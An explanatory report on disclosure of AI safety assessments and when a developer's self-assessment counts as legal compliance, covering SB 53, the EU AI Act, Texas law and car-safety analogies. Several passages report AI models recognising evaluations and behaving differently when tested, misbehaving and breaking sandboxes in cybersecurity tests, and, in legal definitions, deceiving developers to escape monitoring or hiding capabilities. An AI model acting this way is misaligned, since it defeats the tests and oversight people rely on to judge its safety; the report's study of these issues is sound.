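# Disclosure of AI safety assessments and when self-assessment counts as evidence of compliance

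## Safety assessments and the people who rely on them

A safety assessment of an AI model is a study of whether the model could help cause severe harm and whether its safeguards are strong enough to prevent that. The assessments that matter most in law come from frontier developers, the companies that train models with more computing power than a threshold set in a frontier AI law (10^26 operations in California). These are called self-assessments because the developer runs most of the tests itself, on a model it owns and expects to sell, and judges the results against rules it wrote.

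Developers publish these assessments in a few standard documents. A safety framework lists the dangerous capabilities a company tests for, the thresholds at which they become a concern, and the safeguards it will then apply. Companies give these frameworks different names, such as "preparedness framework" or "responsible scaling policy". A system card accompanies a new model and describes its tests, their results and the decision to release it. Some companies also publish a periodic risk report, which covers all of their models at a given date.

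### One assessment from start to finish

On September 1, 2026, the AI company Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has filters that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser filters, for vetted users. Before the release, Anthropic had to decide, among other things, how much help the model could give to someone trying to make a chemical or biological weapon.

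That decision depends on a threshold, a description of an ability that would call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company's safety framework since July 8, has two thresholds for these weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. A model crosses CB-1, the known-weapons threshold, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon that could do catastrophic damage. CB-2, the novel-weapons threshold, is much higher. A model crosses it if it can replace the expertise whose scarcity now limits the development of new weapons, so that a team with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs would no longer need to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

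Anyone can read these thresholds, but an outsider cannot work out in advance which test score would cross them. They are written in words, not numbers, and Anthropic concedes in the policy that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed them. The company can also change the thresholds. It revised the one for novel weapons in May 2026, about three months before applying it to Mythos 5.1, though it recorded the change in a public log.

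According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company's own staff ran most of the safety tests. For weapons risks, they combined exercises run by people with automated tasks, such as designing RNA sequences. Outside evaluators also tested versions of the model with and without its training to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic used their input in both its risk judgements and its launch decision. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, examined a different danger, the model's ability to speed up AI research, and reached findings consistent with Anthropic's. The public can see the methods and scores that Anthropic publishes but cannot tell how many test runs it left out.

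Internal review is even harder to observe. Anthropic has a written procedure for its periodic risk reports. In-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues look for gaps in the method. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with a role in the company's governance, receive the report and the internal criticism after that approval. Anthropic needs their approval only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger that rival models already pose.

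The policy gives less detail about the review of a single new model, beyond making the Responsible Scaling Officer responsible for approving deployment decisions based on the risk assessments. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews system cards at length, reported that an evaluation team's work on an earlier model went to a team of internal critics, then to the Responsible Scaling Officer, and finally to the chief executive, who decided. An outsider can therefore learn who reviews an assessment, but the policy contains no promise to publish the reviewers' objections.

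Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the known-weapons threshold but not the novel-weapons one, a judgement it held "with some uncertainty". It released Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as the previous Fable. By contrast, in April 2026 Anthropic chose not to make an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. People can see at once whether they can use a model, but they depend on the company's account for the reasons behind a release decision.

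That account is the system card, which for Mythos 5.1 ran to more than 200 pages, many of them about matters other than catastrophic risk. Later cards build on earlier ones. Three weeks later, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic again found that its model fell short of the novel-weapons threshold, partly because the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept it below the threshold. Building on earlier assessments is a sensible way to save effort, but a mistake in one can carry over into the next.

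Anthropic also promises a periodic risk report, on a separate schedule, every three to six months. It covers every model the company offers to the public and some that it uses only internally. The public version has redactions, which the company must disclose, while at least 200 employees see the full text. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, is largely an argument about whether the company's models might work against its wishes. It has a section on the review that precedes a model's use inside the company and another on limitations, including that the models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. Around the same time, the company raised its estimate of the risk of models causing catastrophic harm by working against its wishes from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents of misbehaviour by its models during cybersecurity tests. The September system card repeated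 the new estimate.

### From voluntary promises to legal duties

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. It promised then to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Other developers followed, and after a 2024 summit of governments and companies in Seoul, the number of companies with a framework reached twelve. The frameworks were voluntary, and their content was thin. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the twelve documents against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest, so the assessment described above comes from one of the better-documented companies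 in the industry. Companies could also change their promises. Anthropic had issued nine versions of its framework by July 2026, five of them that year. In the February 2026 rewrite, it separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it recommended to the whole industry.

In 2025 and 2026 legislators made much of this practice a legal duty. According to GovAI, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act build partly on the voluntary frameworks. Illinois now has a frontier AI law as well. Anthropic keeps a separate compliance framework for its Californian and European obligations. SpaceX and Anthropic also went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which by then also owned the Grok models, raised $75 billion when it listed in June. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant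 Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the offering as the largest in history, worth more than $107 billion including private placements. According to Anthropic's *Announcements*, the company had released its newest models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on November 9 and begun presenting the offering to investors the next day.

### Three audiences

The public is the oldest and most varied audience. It includes people who use a chatbot, firms that build products on a model, researchers, journalists and campaigners. They decide whether to use the model, what to trust it with, and whether to press for stricter rules. A firm that builds on someone else's model may inherit operational or legal risks along with the technology, as Stelling and colleagues point out. Most of these readers can rely only on the published documents.

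Regulators decide whether a company has met its duties, whether to investigate, and whether the rules have gaps. A government may also decide whether people get access to a model at all. In June 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, the United States government restricted access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of concerns about their capabilities, and lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. The wording of a company's safety framework often makes it hard for officials to show that the company has broken it. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant steps like pausing development. Their study measured what companies had written down, but a company may do more in practice than its framework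 commits it to.

Investors decide whether to buy a company's shares and at what price. A finding about dangerous capabilities affects that price because a model that crosses a threshold may need filters that put off customers, or may be available to only a few of them, as Mythos Preview was. Testing also takes time. Dianne Penn, who leads research product management at Anthropic, told reporters that the company had tested its November models for longer and with new methods, and added, "Pacing is not like pausing." Investors also read warnings that the company has written for them. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* reports that Anthropic cautioned in its prospectus that AI could behave unpredictably and advance faster than the mechanisms for overseeing it.

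Users, regulators and investors may all rely on the same statement, such as that a model "falls short" of the novel-weapons threshold. Users read it as reassurance, regulators as a claim that the company met its obligations, and investors as a sign that the product can stay on sale.

### Three questions about any assessment

Whether people should rely on such a sentence depends on three questions: whether the assessment was done, whether it was reported truthfully, and whether it shows compliance, meaning that the company met a duty under a law or its own framework. People tend to confuse these questions and can easily mistake a good answer to one for a good answer to the others.

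Suppose a company named Larch has promised in its framework to release no model that could guide an untrained person through a dangerous laboratory procedure. It has also promised to check this with tests that bring out the most a model can do, which specialists call elicitation. Larch gives its new model 100 multiple-choice questions, with no search tools and one attempt at each. The model gets 58 right, and Larch had set the danger line at 75. Larch reports the number of questions, the conditions and the score in the system card, and concludes that the model is below the line.

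Larch did the assessment and reported it accurately, including the test conditions, but the card does not show that Larch kept its promise. The test had the model pick the right answer from a list, which is a different skill from guiding a novice at a lab bench, and nobody at Larch tried to get the model's best performance. The model may well be harmless, but the test isn't good enough to establish that.

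The answers change if Larch's own employees run a careful trial with volunteers and find no danger, but Larch writes that independent scientists ran it. The assessment was done and may even show compliance, but the report is false. The answers also change if Larch runs out of time, releases the model anyway, and states plainly in the card that the laboratory tests are unfinished. Then the report is truthful, but Larch has broken its promise to complete the assessment.

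Real system cards contain milder versions of the first case. Anthropic tested how well a variant of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training could run a covert influence campaign. The model scored within the range that the company associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic reported the score and classified the result as inconclusive. The test appeared saturated, meaning it could no longer distinguish between strong models, and it measured success against simulated people. The report was candid, but the result is hard to use for anyone who has to decide whether the model crossed the threshold, because the test was too weak to establish that the model was either dangerous or safe.

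A model can weaken a test by behaving differently when it suspects it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 more often voiced suspicion that they were being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic acknowledged that this evaluation awareness makes behaviour outside the laboratory harder to predict. Three outside groups, the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design, had tested the underlying model before its release. Their involvement is good evidence that testing took place, but the model may still have behaved differently because it suspected a test.

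Critics of system cards who seem to be questioning a company's honesty are often questioning the strength of its evidence. In his review of the Opus 4.6 card, Mowshowitz agreed that Anthropic was right to release the model under its existing safeguards, but he thought that the formal tests had become too weak to support the decision and that the company was relying on overall impressions instead. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but a review of this kind would not have addressed his concern, because it checks whether the company followed the main procedural commitments in its framework. Under the policy, the review does not extend to "substantive outcomes", so a company could pass it every year and still be wrong about what its models can do.

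## How much legal weight a company's own assessment can carry

The legal weight of a company's own assessment depends on the law. For example, Larch's system card reports 58 right answers out of 100. One law might only require Larch to publish the card. Another might let Larch sell the model because it has declared the model compliant, and leave the checking for later. The card might give Larch a defence if the state sued. It might be one piece of evidence among many for an official to weigh, or it might carry no weight until an outsider had confirmed it. Existing laws use all five approaches. They differ in who has the burden of proof (the side that loses if the evidence is inconclusive), what rebuts the assessment, and the consequences of a false one.

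### Filing as the whole duty

Some laws only require a company to publish a statement. Section 54 of the United Kingdom's Modern Slavery Act 2015 requires large businesses to report each year what they have done to keep forced labour out of their operations and supply chains, but a business can comply by stating that it has done nothing.

A government enforcing this duty has to prove only that the statement is missing or lacks a required element, such as a director's signature. It can then ask a court to order the business to publish a proper one. Evidence of forced labour in a supplier's factory would not show a breach, because the duty concerns only the statement. The section has no penalty for a false statement, so a company that lies in one faces more legal risk under other laws, such as those against deceiving customers or investors. California's frontier AI law also makes publication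 a duty in its own right. Publication lets outsiders check what a company says, but filing on time does not show that the contents are correct.

### Declarations that allow a sale

American carmakers certify that their own new models meet federal safety standards and may then sell them. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) does not approve models before sale.

In a notice on its test procedures, NHTSA (2020) explained that the law sets two separate requirements. The vehicle must meet every standard that applies to it, and the manufacturer must use reasonable care in certifying that it does. There are more than 60 standards, and a typical one combines a limit with a way of measuring it. For instance, material inside the cabin may not burn faster than 102 millimetres a minute, and the agency has a set procedure for burning a sample in a metal cabinet. The manufacturer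 need not run that procedure and may instead rely on computer simulation or engineering analysis if this gives it good reason to expect that the vehicle would pass.

The agency has to find faults itself, so it buys vehicles that manufacturers have already certified and pays independent laboratories to test them. A failed test is prima facie evidence of a violation, meaning that it establishes the violation unless the manufacturer can rebut it. The manufacturer's certificate does not count as a rebuttal. A manufacturer that cannot rebut the result has to recall the vehicles and repair them free of charge, even if it took reasonable care.

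A manufacturer that took reasonable care may escape civil penalties, though not the recall. The United States Code's *Certification of compliance* (2020) also forbids a company to issue a certificate if, using reasonable care, it has reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material respect. *Civil penalties for violations of specified provisions of Title 49* (2026), in the online Code of Federal Regulations, sets the maximum penalty at $27,874 for each vehicle and $139,356,994 for a related series of violations. At the maximum rate per vehicle, a manufacturer would reach the cap for a series at about 5,000 vehicles, so for a large carmaker the recall can be a bigger threat than the fine.

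The European Union has chosen a similar arrangement for most high-risk AI systems, the AI Act's term for systems with sensitive uses such as screening job applicants. Annex VI of the Act, *Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, assigns the entire assessment to the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. The provider verifies its own quality management system, examines its technical documentation against the Act's requirements, and checks that its design process and post-sale monitoring match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. According to VDE, a German testing and certification organisation, providers can use this procedure for most of the sensitive uses the Act lists, but can use it for biometric systems only if they have applied recognised standards.

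Those standards also affect the burden of proof. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, one written at the Commission's request and published in the EU's Official Journal, gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat it as meeting the requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Without such a standard, a provider must use its own documents to show that it complies when an authority asks for them. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching a provider's duties, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities misleading information.

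Nobody yet knows how well this will work, because no provider has had to use it. The standards are late, which is one reason the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, says the new starting dates are December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and August 2, 2028 for those inside other products.

### Assessments that support a defence

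The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 1, 2026, bans certain intentional abuses of AI, such as building a system meant to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A court may not hold a defendant liable if the defendant discovered the violation through its own testing, including red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave.

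The Act protects a defendant that discovers a violation through an internal review process, if it also substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, describes the protection more broadly, listing substantial compliance with NIST's framework as a safe harbour in its own right, which would protect any company that complied. On the Act's wording, this clause gives no defence to a company that followed NIST's advice fully but never noticed the violation, however carefully it assessed itself.

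The defence also fits awkwardly with bans on intentional conduct, because a company that meant to break the law would already know about most of the violation. It may be most useful to a large company that discovers a violation by one of its teams. The clause does not require the company to fix or report the problem, though a court might be reluctant to protect a company that did neither.

The Act creates a rebuttable presumption that a defendant used reasonable care "as required under this chapter". In principle this leaves the state to prove carelessness, but it may have little effect because the bans depend on intent and no other provision in the chapter mentions reasonable care. A defendant relying on its own discovery of a violation would normally have to prove that discovery, most obviously with dated test records. The attorney general could rebut it by showing that the company had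 known about the violation all along.

Before suing, the attorney general must give the company 60 days' notice. The company avoids the lawsuit if it cures the violation in that time and says so in a written statement with supporting documents. The penalty for breaching that statement is $10,000 to $12,000, the same as for a curable violation and far less than the $80,000 to $200,000 for an incurable one.

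Colorado passed a similar rule in its 2024 AI Act but repealed the Act in May 2026, before it took effect. The rule gave a defence to companies that found and cured their own violations while following a recognised risk framework. The replacement law drops the duty to conduct impact assessments, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, reports that a 60-day period for curing violations replaces the old defence. Skadden's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Its AI Act* (2026) says the new law takes effect on January 1, 2027, provided the state attorney general finishes the necessary rules by then. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) adds that a lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, could delay the start date.

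### Evidence for an official to weigh

Sometimes no official test fits a product, so an authority has little evidence except the company's assessment. NHTSA met this problem with cars that have no steering wheel. Its test for electronic stability control, which helps a driver keep control in a skid, uses a machine that turns the steering wheel in a set pattern. In 2016 the agency told Google that a manufacturer could not certify a car if the agency had no means of verifying that the car complied.

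In 2020 NHTSA reversed that position, partly because it thought the rule forced manufacturers to design cars around the tests. A manufacturer may now certify such a car based on simulations or alternative tests, if it uses reasonable care, but it must expect the agency to examine its reasons more closely. NHTSA can demand the data, repeat the company's tests or apply its own engineering judgement. If a flaw in the method made a failing car appear to pass, the agency can find that the car does not comply.

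In July 2022, Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, announced that it had certified a vehicle without driving controls as meeting federal safety standards, when others in the industry were seeking exemptions. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the closing summary of the case, the agency ordered Zoox to explain the basis for its certificate, opened an investigation covering 64 vehicles, and inspected two of them. In December 2024, 29 months after the announcement, NHTSA reported several apparent violations. Zoox then applied for an exemption, which NHTSA granted in August 2025 on condition that Zoox cover or remove every statement that the vehicle met all the standards.

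The agency closed the case without a final finding that the certificate was false, and the summary mentions no fine. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that Zoox has since received a commercial exemption, which allows it to move towards charging fares. The burden of showing a violation remained with NHTSA, which could not simply point to a failed test. The case shows how much effort an authority may need to reject a self-assessment when it has no test of its own.

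Texas officials can use company assessments in much the same way. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general may demand the metrics a company uses to evaluate its system and any limitations it knows about, but does not have to believe the answers. At this grade, the penalty for a false assessment usually depends on separate rules about lying to officials. Under the federal vehicle rules, for example, a company that knowingly and wilfully gives NHTSA materially false information, after certifying it as accurate, faces a penalty of up to $6,823 a day, to a maximum of $1,364,624. The maximum penalty for selling vehicles that fail the standards is about a hundred times as large.

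### Assessments that need an outsider

Under Annex VII of the EU's AI Act, a company's assessment is only an application to a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check products. Providers of biometric systems must use this procedure if they have no recognised standards to apply.

The notified body examines the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. It gets full access to the training and testing data where it needs them, and it can ask for more evidence or further tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself. It can examine the trained model, including its parameters, but only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable ways of verifying compliance have failed. The provider must also declare that it has not made the same application to another notified body, which makes it harder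 to seek out a lenient one.

The provider has the burden of proof from the start, because it cannot sell the system without a certificate. The notified body can reject the provider's conclusion based on the documents alone or on the results of its own tests, and must give detailed reasons. A provider that submits a false application can therefore lose access to the market, and misleading a notified body carries the same fine as misleading an authority. After approval, the notified body audits the provider periodically and must assess any change that could affect compliance.

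This grade could apply to some frontier developers. The 2026 amendments make the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, responsible for the outside assessment of certain high-risk systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Notified bodies will carry out these assessments on the AI Office's behalf, and the provider will pay them. Companies normally pay their outside auditors too, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires such auditors to attest to many listed companies' assessments of their financial controls.

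### What a signature can cost

A self-assessment can also expose a company to a liability it would not otherwise have. The US Defense Department runs the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme for the firms it hires. Level 1, the lowest, is for firms that handle only routine information about their contracts. Each year the firm checks itself against 15 basic safeguards, such as limiting who can log in to its computers, and must meet all of them. One of its senior officials then affirms in a government database that the firm complies. The firm must keep its evidence for six years, but no outsider has to check the assessment before the firm can win a contract.

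The official's affirmation can expose the firm to liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. A firm that obtains payment through a false affirmation can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each false claim. The government has to show that, more likely than not, the affirmation was false, the falsehood was material to payment, and the firm knew of it. Knowledge includes reckless disregard for the truth, which can cover an official who signs without checking. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the proceeds, which gives the people best placed to spot a false assessment a reason to report it.

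MORSECORP, a Massachusetts defence contractor, paid $4.6 million in a 2025 settlement of a case involving an older scoring rule that also relied on self-assessment. According to the Justice Department, the firm reported a security score of 104 in January 2021, close to the maximum of 110. In July 2022 a consultant told the firm that its score was actually minus 142, but it did not correct its entry until June 2023, three months after it had received a subpoena. The consultant's finding made the firm's position much worse, because the firm could hardly claim after that that it did not know the score was wrong.

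The False Claims Act protects government money, so publishing a misleading system card would not by itself violate it. An AI developer could be liable if it made the same misleading claims to win or keep a federal contract.

### What justifies more weight

A self-assessment can reasonably carry more weight when the company must meet a fixed external standard, others can repeat the test, the company keeps its records, and it faces a real chance of inspection. Car safety usually meets all four conditions. Frontier AI evaluation meets the first poorly and only partly meets the rest.

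A carmaker cannot change the 102-millimetre limit, but Anthropic wrote its own weapons thresholds and has already revised one of them. Even if such a revision is an improvement, staying below a threshold is weaker evidence of safety when the company can change the threshold itself. EU legislators have already made self-assessment depend on outside standards for some products that contain AI. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment by following harmonised standards. Under the 2026 amendments, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Frontier developers have no comparable standard for how dangerous a model may be. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models and NIST's framework mainly describe processes for managing risk.

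Repeatable tests matter because they let someone else settle a disagreement. Quoting a court ruling, NHTSA says it wants its results to come from measuring instruments "as opposed to the subjective opinions of human beings". Some AI tests come close to this. Another team could give Larch's model the same 100 questions under the same conditions and expect a similar score. But trials with real people, which better reflect the danger that Larch promised to check for, are slower and harder to reproduce. Experts often make the final judgement, as they did for Mythos 5.1. Evaluation awareness is another problem, because a model that recognises a test may behave well every time anyone runs it.

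Carmakers may also certify a vehicle on engineering judgement, but NHTSA can check that judgement against its own test for almost every car. Frontier AI evaluation looks more like the Zoox case, where the agency had to work through the company's reasoning and took more than two years. This difference is a reason to hold AI developers to a stricter rule than carmakers.

Record-keeping is the easiest of the four to fix because it requires no scientific progress. A developer could save every test run, the prompts and settings, and the exact version of the model it tested. An inspector could then see whether the published scores were typical or whether the company had picked them from many attempts, which readers cannot tell from a system card.

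Inspections are harder to arrange for AI models than for cars. NHTSA, which has run a compliance testing programme since 1968, can buy the same cars as any other customer. An official can also buy access to a public AI model, but that model has filters and is trained to refuse dangerous requests. To find out what it could do without those safeguards, the official needs a version the company does not sell and specialists who know how to test it. Outside testers such as METR work with the developer's cooperation, so the developer knows who will do the testing and which model they will see, whereas a carmaker does not know which of its cars NHTSA will buy.

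## California, New York and Illinois: filing reports and following one's own framework

Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, report on each new model and make no misleading statements about the risks. It does not require anyone outside the company to test a model. The developer still chooses the tests and risk thresholds, but the state can now sue it for ignoring them.

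The main duties are in California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. Most of them apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller frontier developer has to publish only a report of basic facts about each model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses, and can lawfully leave out the model's dangers. The examples below assume that Larch is large.

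The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, describes this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice to thousands of people, one at a time, falls outside this definition.

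### Writing a framework and following it

Subdivision (a) requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten matters, including how it sets danger thresholds and tests for them, what safeguards it applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects its models from theft, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally.

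The law sets no minimum for any of these. According to the committee's analysis, developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Larch could set its danger line at 75 right answers or at 95, and could probably write that it uses no outside evaluators.

The words "comply with" give the framework its legal force. Since 2026, a company that ignores its framework breaks a Californian statute as well as a promise to the public. But the duty is only as strict as the promise. Larch has promised not to release any model that could guide an untrained person through a dangerous laboratory procedure, and a court could apply that promise. If Larch had written that it "may consider" delaying such a model, it could release the model and still claim to have followed the framework. Stelling and colleagues found that kind of wording in most of the frameworks they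 scored in 2025.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year and may change it at any time. After a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The law does not require it to publish before the change takes effect, so Larch could relax a rule on Monday, release a model under the relaxed rule on Tuesday, and publish the new text three weeks later. Until then, Larch's website would still show the old rule. If Larch said during that time that the model met its published framework, it would risk breaking the separate ban on misleading statements.

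### The report on each new model

Under subdivision (c), a large developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must summarise the catastrophic-risk assessments done under the framework, their results, how much outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps the developer took to follow the framework.

These are only summaries. The subdivision does not mention the number of attempts, the test conditions or the elicitation effort, all of which a reader would need to judge Larch's 58 out of 100. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet the requirement about them by saying it used none. The law encourages developers to match industry best practice but does not require it.

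A developer that includes this information in a system card "shall be deemed in compliance" with the reporting requirement. This clause does much less than the European presumption of conformity, which it resembles. It settles where the information may appear, so a company that already publishes system cards does not have to write a second document. It does not affect the duty to follow the framework or the ban on misleading statements, which are in other subdivisions.

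If Larch's card falsely states that independent scientists ran its trial with volunteers, Larch has used an acceptable format but made a false statement about how it manages risk. It may not even benefit from the clause, which protects a developer that publishes the actual extent of outside involvement.

### What the public does not see

A model that only the developer's own staff use needs no transparency report, however capable it is, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party. For internal use, subdivision (d) instead requires a large developer to send summaries of its assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

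An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public. The enacted law keeps them confidential, exempts them from public records requests, and limits access within the office to staff with a specific need. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what a company tells the state about its internal models with what it tells everyone else.

Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days, and must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition of an incident is narrow, because several categories include only events that cause actual harm. For example, a loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. No injury is required if a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to elicit it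 and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

Developers may black out parts of the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years. The duty to keep information covers only material removed from a published document. The section does not require developers to save every test run, so records showing whether Larch's score was typical could be gone when an investigator asks for them.

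### False statements and honest mistakes

Subdivision (e) prohibits all frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. Large developers are also prohibited from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. Neither ban is limited to official filings, so a statement in a blog post, interview or sales presentation could violate the law, just as one in a system card could.

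The subdivision exempts a statement only if the developer made it in good faith and it was "reasonable under the circumstances". The exception would not protect Larch if its head of safety sincerely trusted a test that no competent specialist would trust. Nor would it protect Larch if the evidence supported its claim but emails showed that the person who wrote it believed it was false. The section does not specify who has to prove good faith, though courts generally expect a party that relies on an exception to prove that it applies.

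The exception covers only statements. The duty to comply with the framework has no similar exception, so a developer that honestly misreads its own framework may avoid liability for what it said about a release but still be liable for the release itself.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the exception was one of several late changes that legislators made to answer the bill's opponents before a hearing on September 11, 2025. The other changes cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million, and removed a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed a more demanding bill the year before, signed this one later that month.

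The penalty under SB 53 depends on how serious the violation is, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to have the full set of duties. Only the Attorney General can sue to collect the penalty, so a customer or competitor misled by a system card has no claim under the law.

The Attorney General sees mostly what companies publish, so much of the enforcement depends on insiders. The law protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents when they report what they have reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the company's disclosure duties. Their evidence could decide whether a company acted in good faith, since that depends on what people in the company believed at the time. The late amendments removed contractors from this protection.

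### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also relies on published safety frameworks and penalties for false statements. It is stricter than California's law in some respects. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. New York is also setting up an office to oversee developers within its Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, whereas California's cap does not rise for repeat violations.

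Illinois's SB 315 also requires disclosure and adds the independent audit that California dropped. A separate California measure, SB 813, deals with outside verification. A developer operating in all three states will probably want to use one framework and one system card. If it does, a false sentence in the card could cause it legal trouble in more than one state.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

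The first public argument about whether a company had broken SB 53 began about five weeks after the law took effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the model was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. In effect, OpenAI was classifying the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks.

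The framework required special safeguards against models at that level acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they could do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards. If so, OpenAI might have broken a commitment that SB 53 had just made binding.

OpenAI replied that the model did not need these safeguards. It read the framework as requiring them only when a High cybersecurity rating occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over extended periods. The company conceded that the wording was ambiguous and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card published with the model. It told Nolan it was confident that it had complied with SB 53.

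OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy evaluations, which test related skills that are easier to measure, to judge that the model lacked this ability. Its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, then confirmed the result.

The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced model of its own had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks without help. It added that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguous rule before the release. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous. He thought OpenAI was claiming ambiguity to avoid admitting that it had departed from its plan.

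The Attorney General's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny any investigation. That refusal is not evidence for either side. The dispute raises three legal issues that are easy to confuse: whether OpenAI broke its framework, whether it misled the public, and whether it can rely on the exception for honest and reasonable statements.

### Whether OpenAI broke its framework

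A court would first have to decide which document bound OpenAI. SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the law, but a company may have other safety policies. Anthropic, for example, keeps a separate compliance framework for California. In the reply that Nolan reported, OpenAI disputed what the Preparedness Framework meant but did not claim that it fell outside the law.

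According to the Midas Project, a High cybersecurity rating was enough to require the safeguards. If so, the state would only have to show that OpenAI gave the model that rating and released it without them. The rating was public, but an outsider had inferred that the safeguards were missing. In its defence, OpenAI said they were unnecessary and did not claim to have put them in place.

On OpenAI's reading, the state would also have to show that the model had long-range autonomy, and the weakness of the tests would help OpenAI. The Midas Project is right that proxy tests could not rule out autonomy, but in an ordinary civil case the state would have to prove that the model probably had it, and would lose if the evidence were inconclusive.

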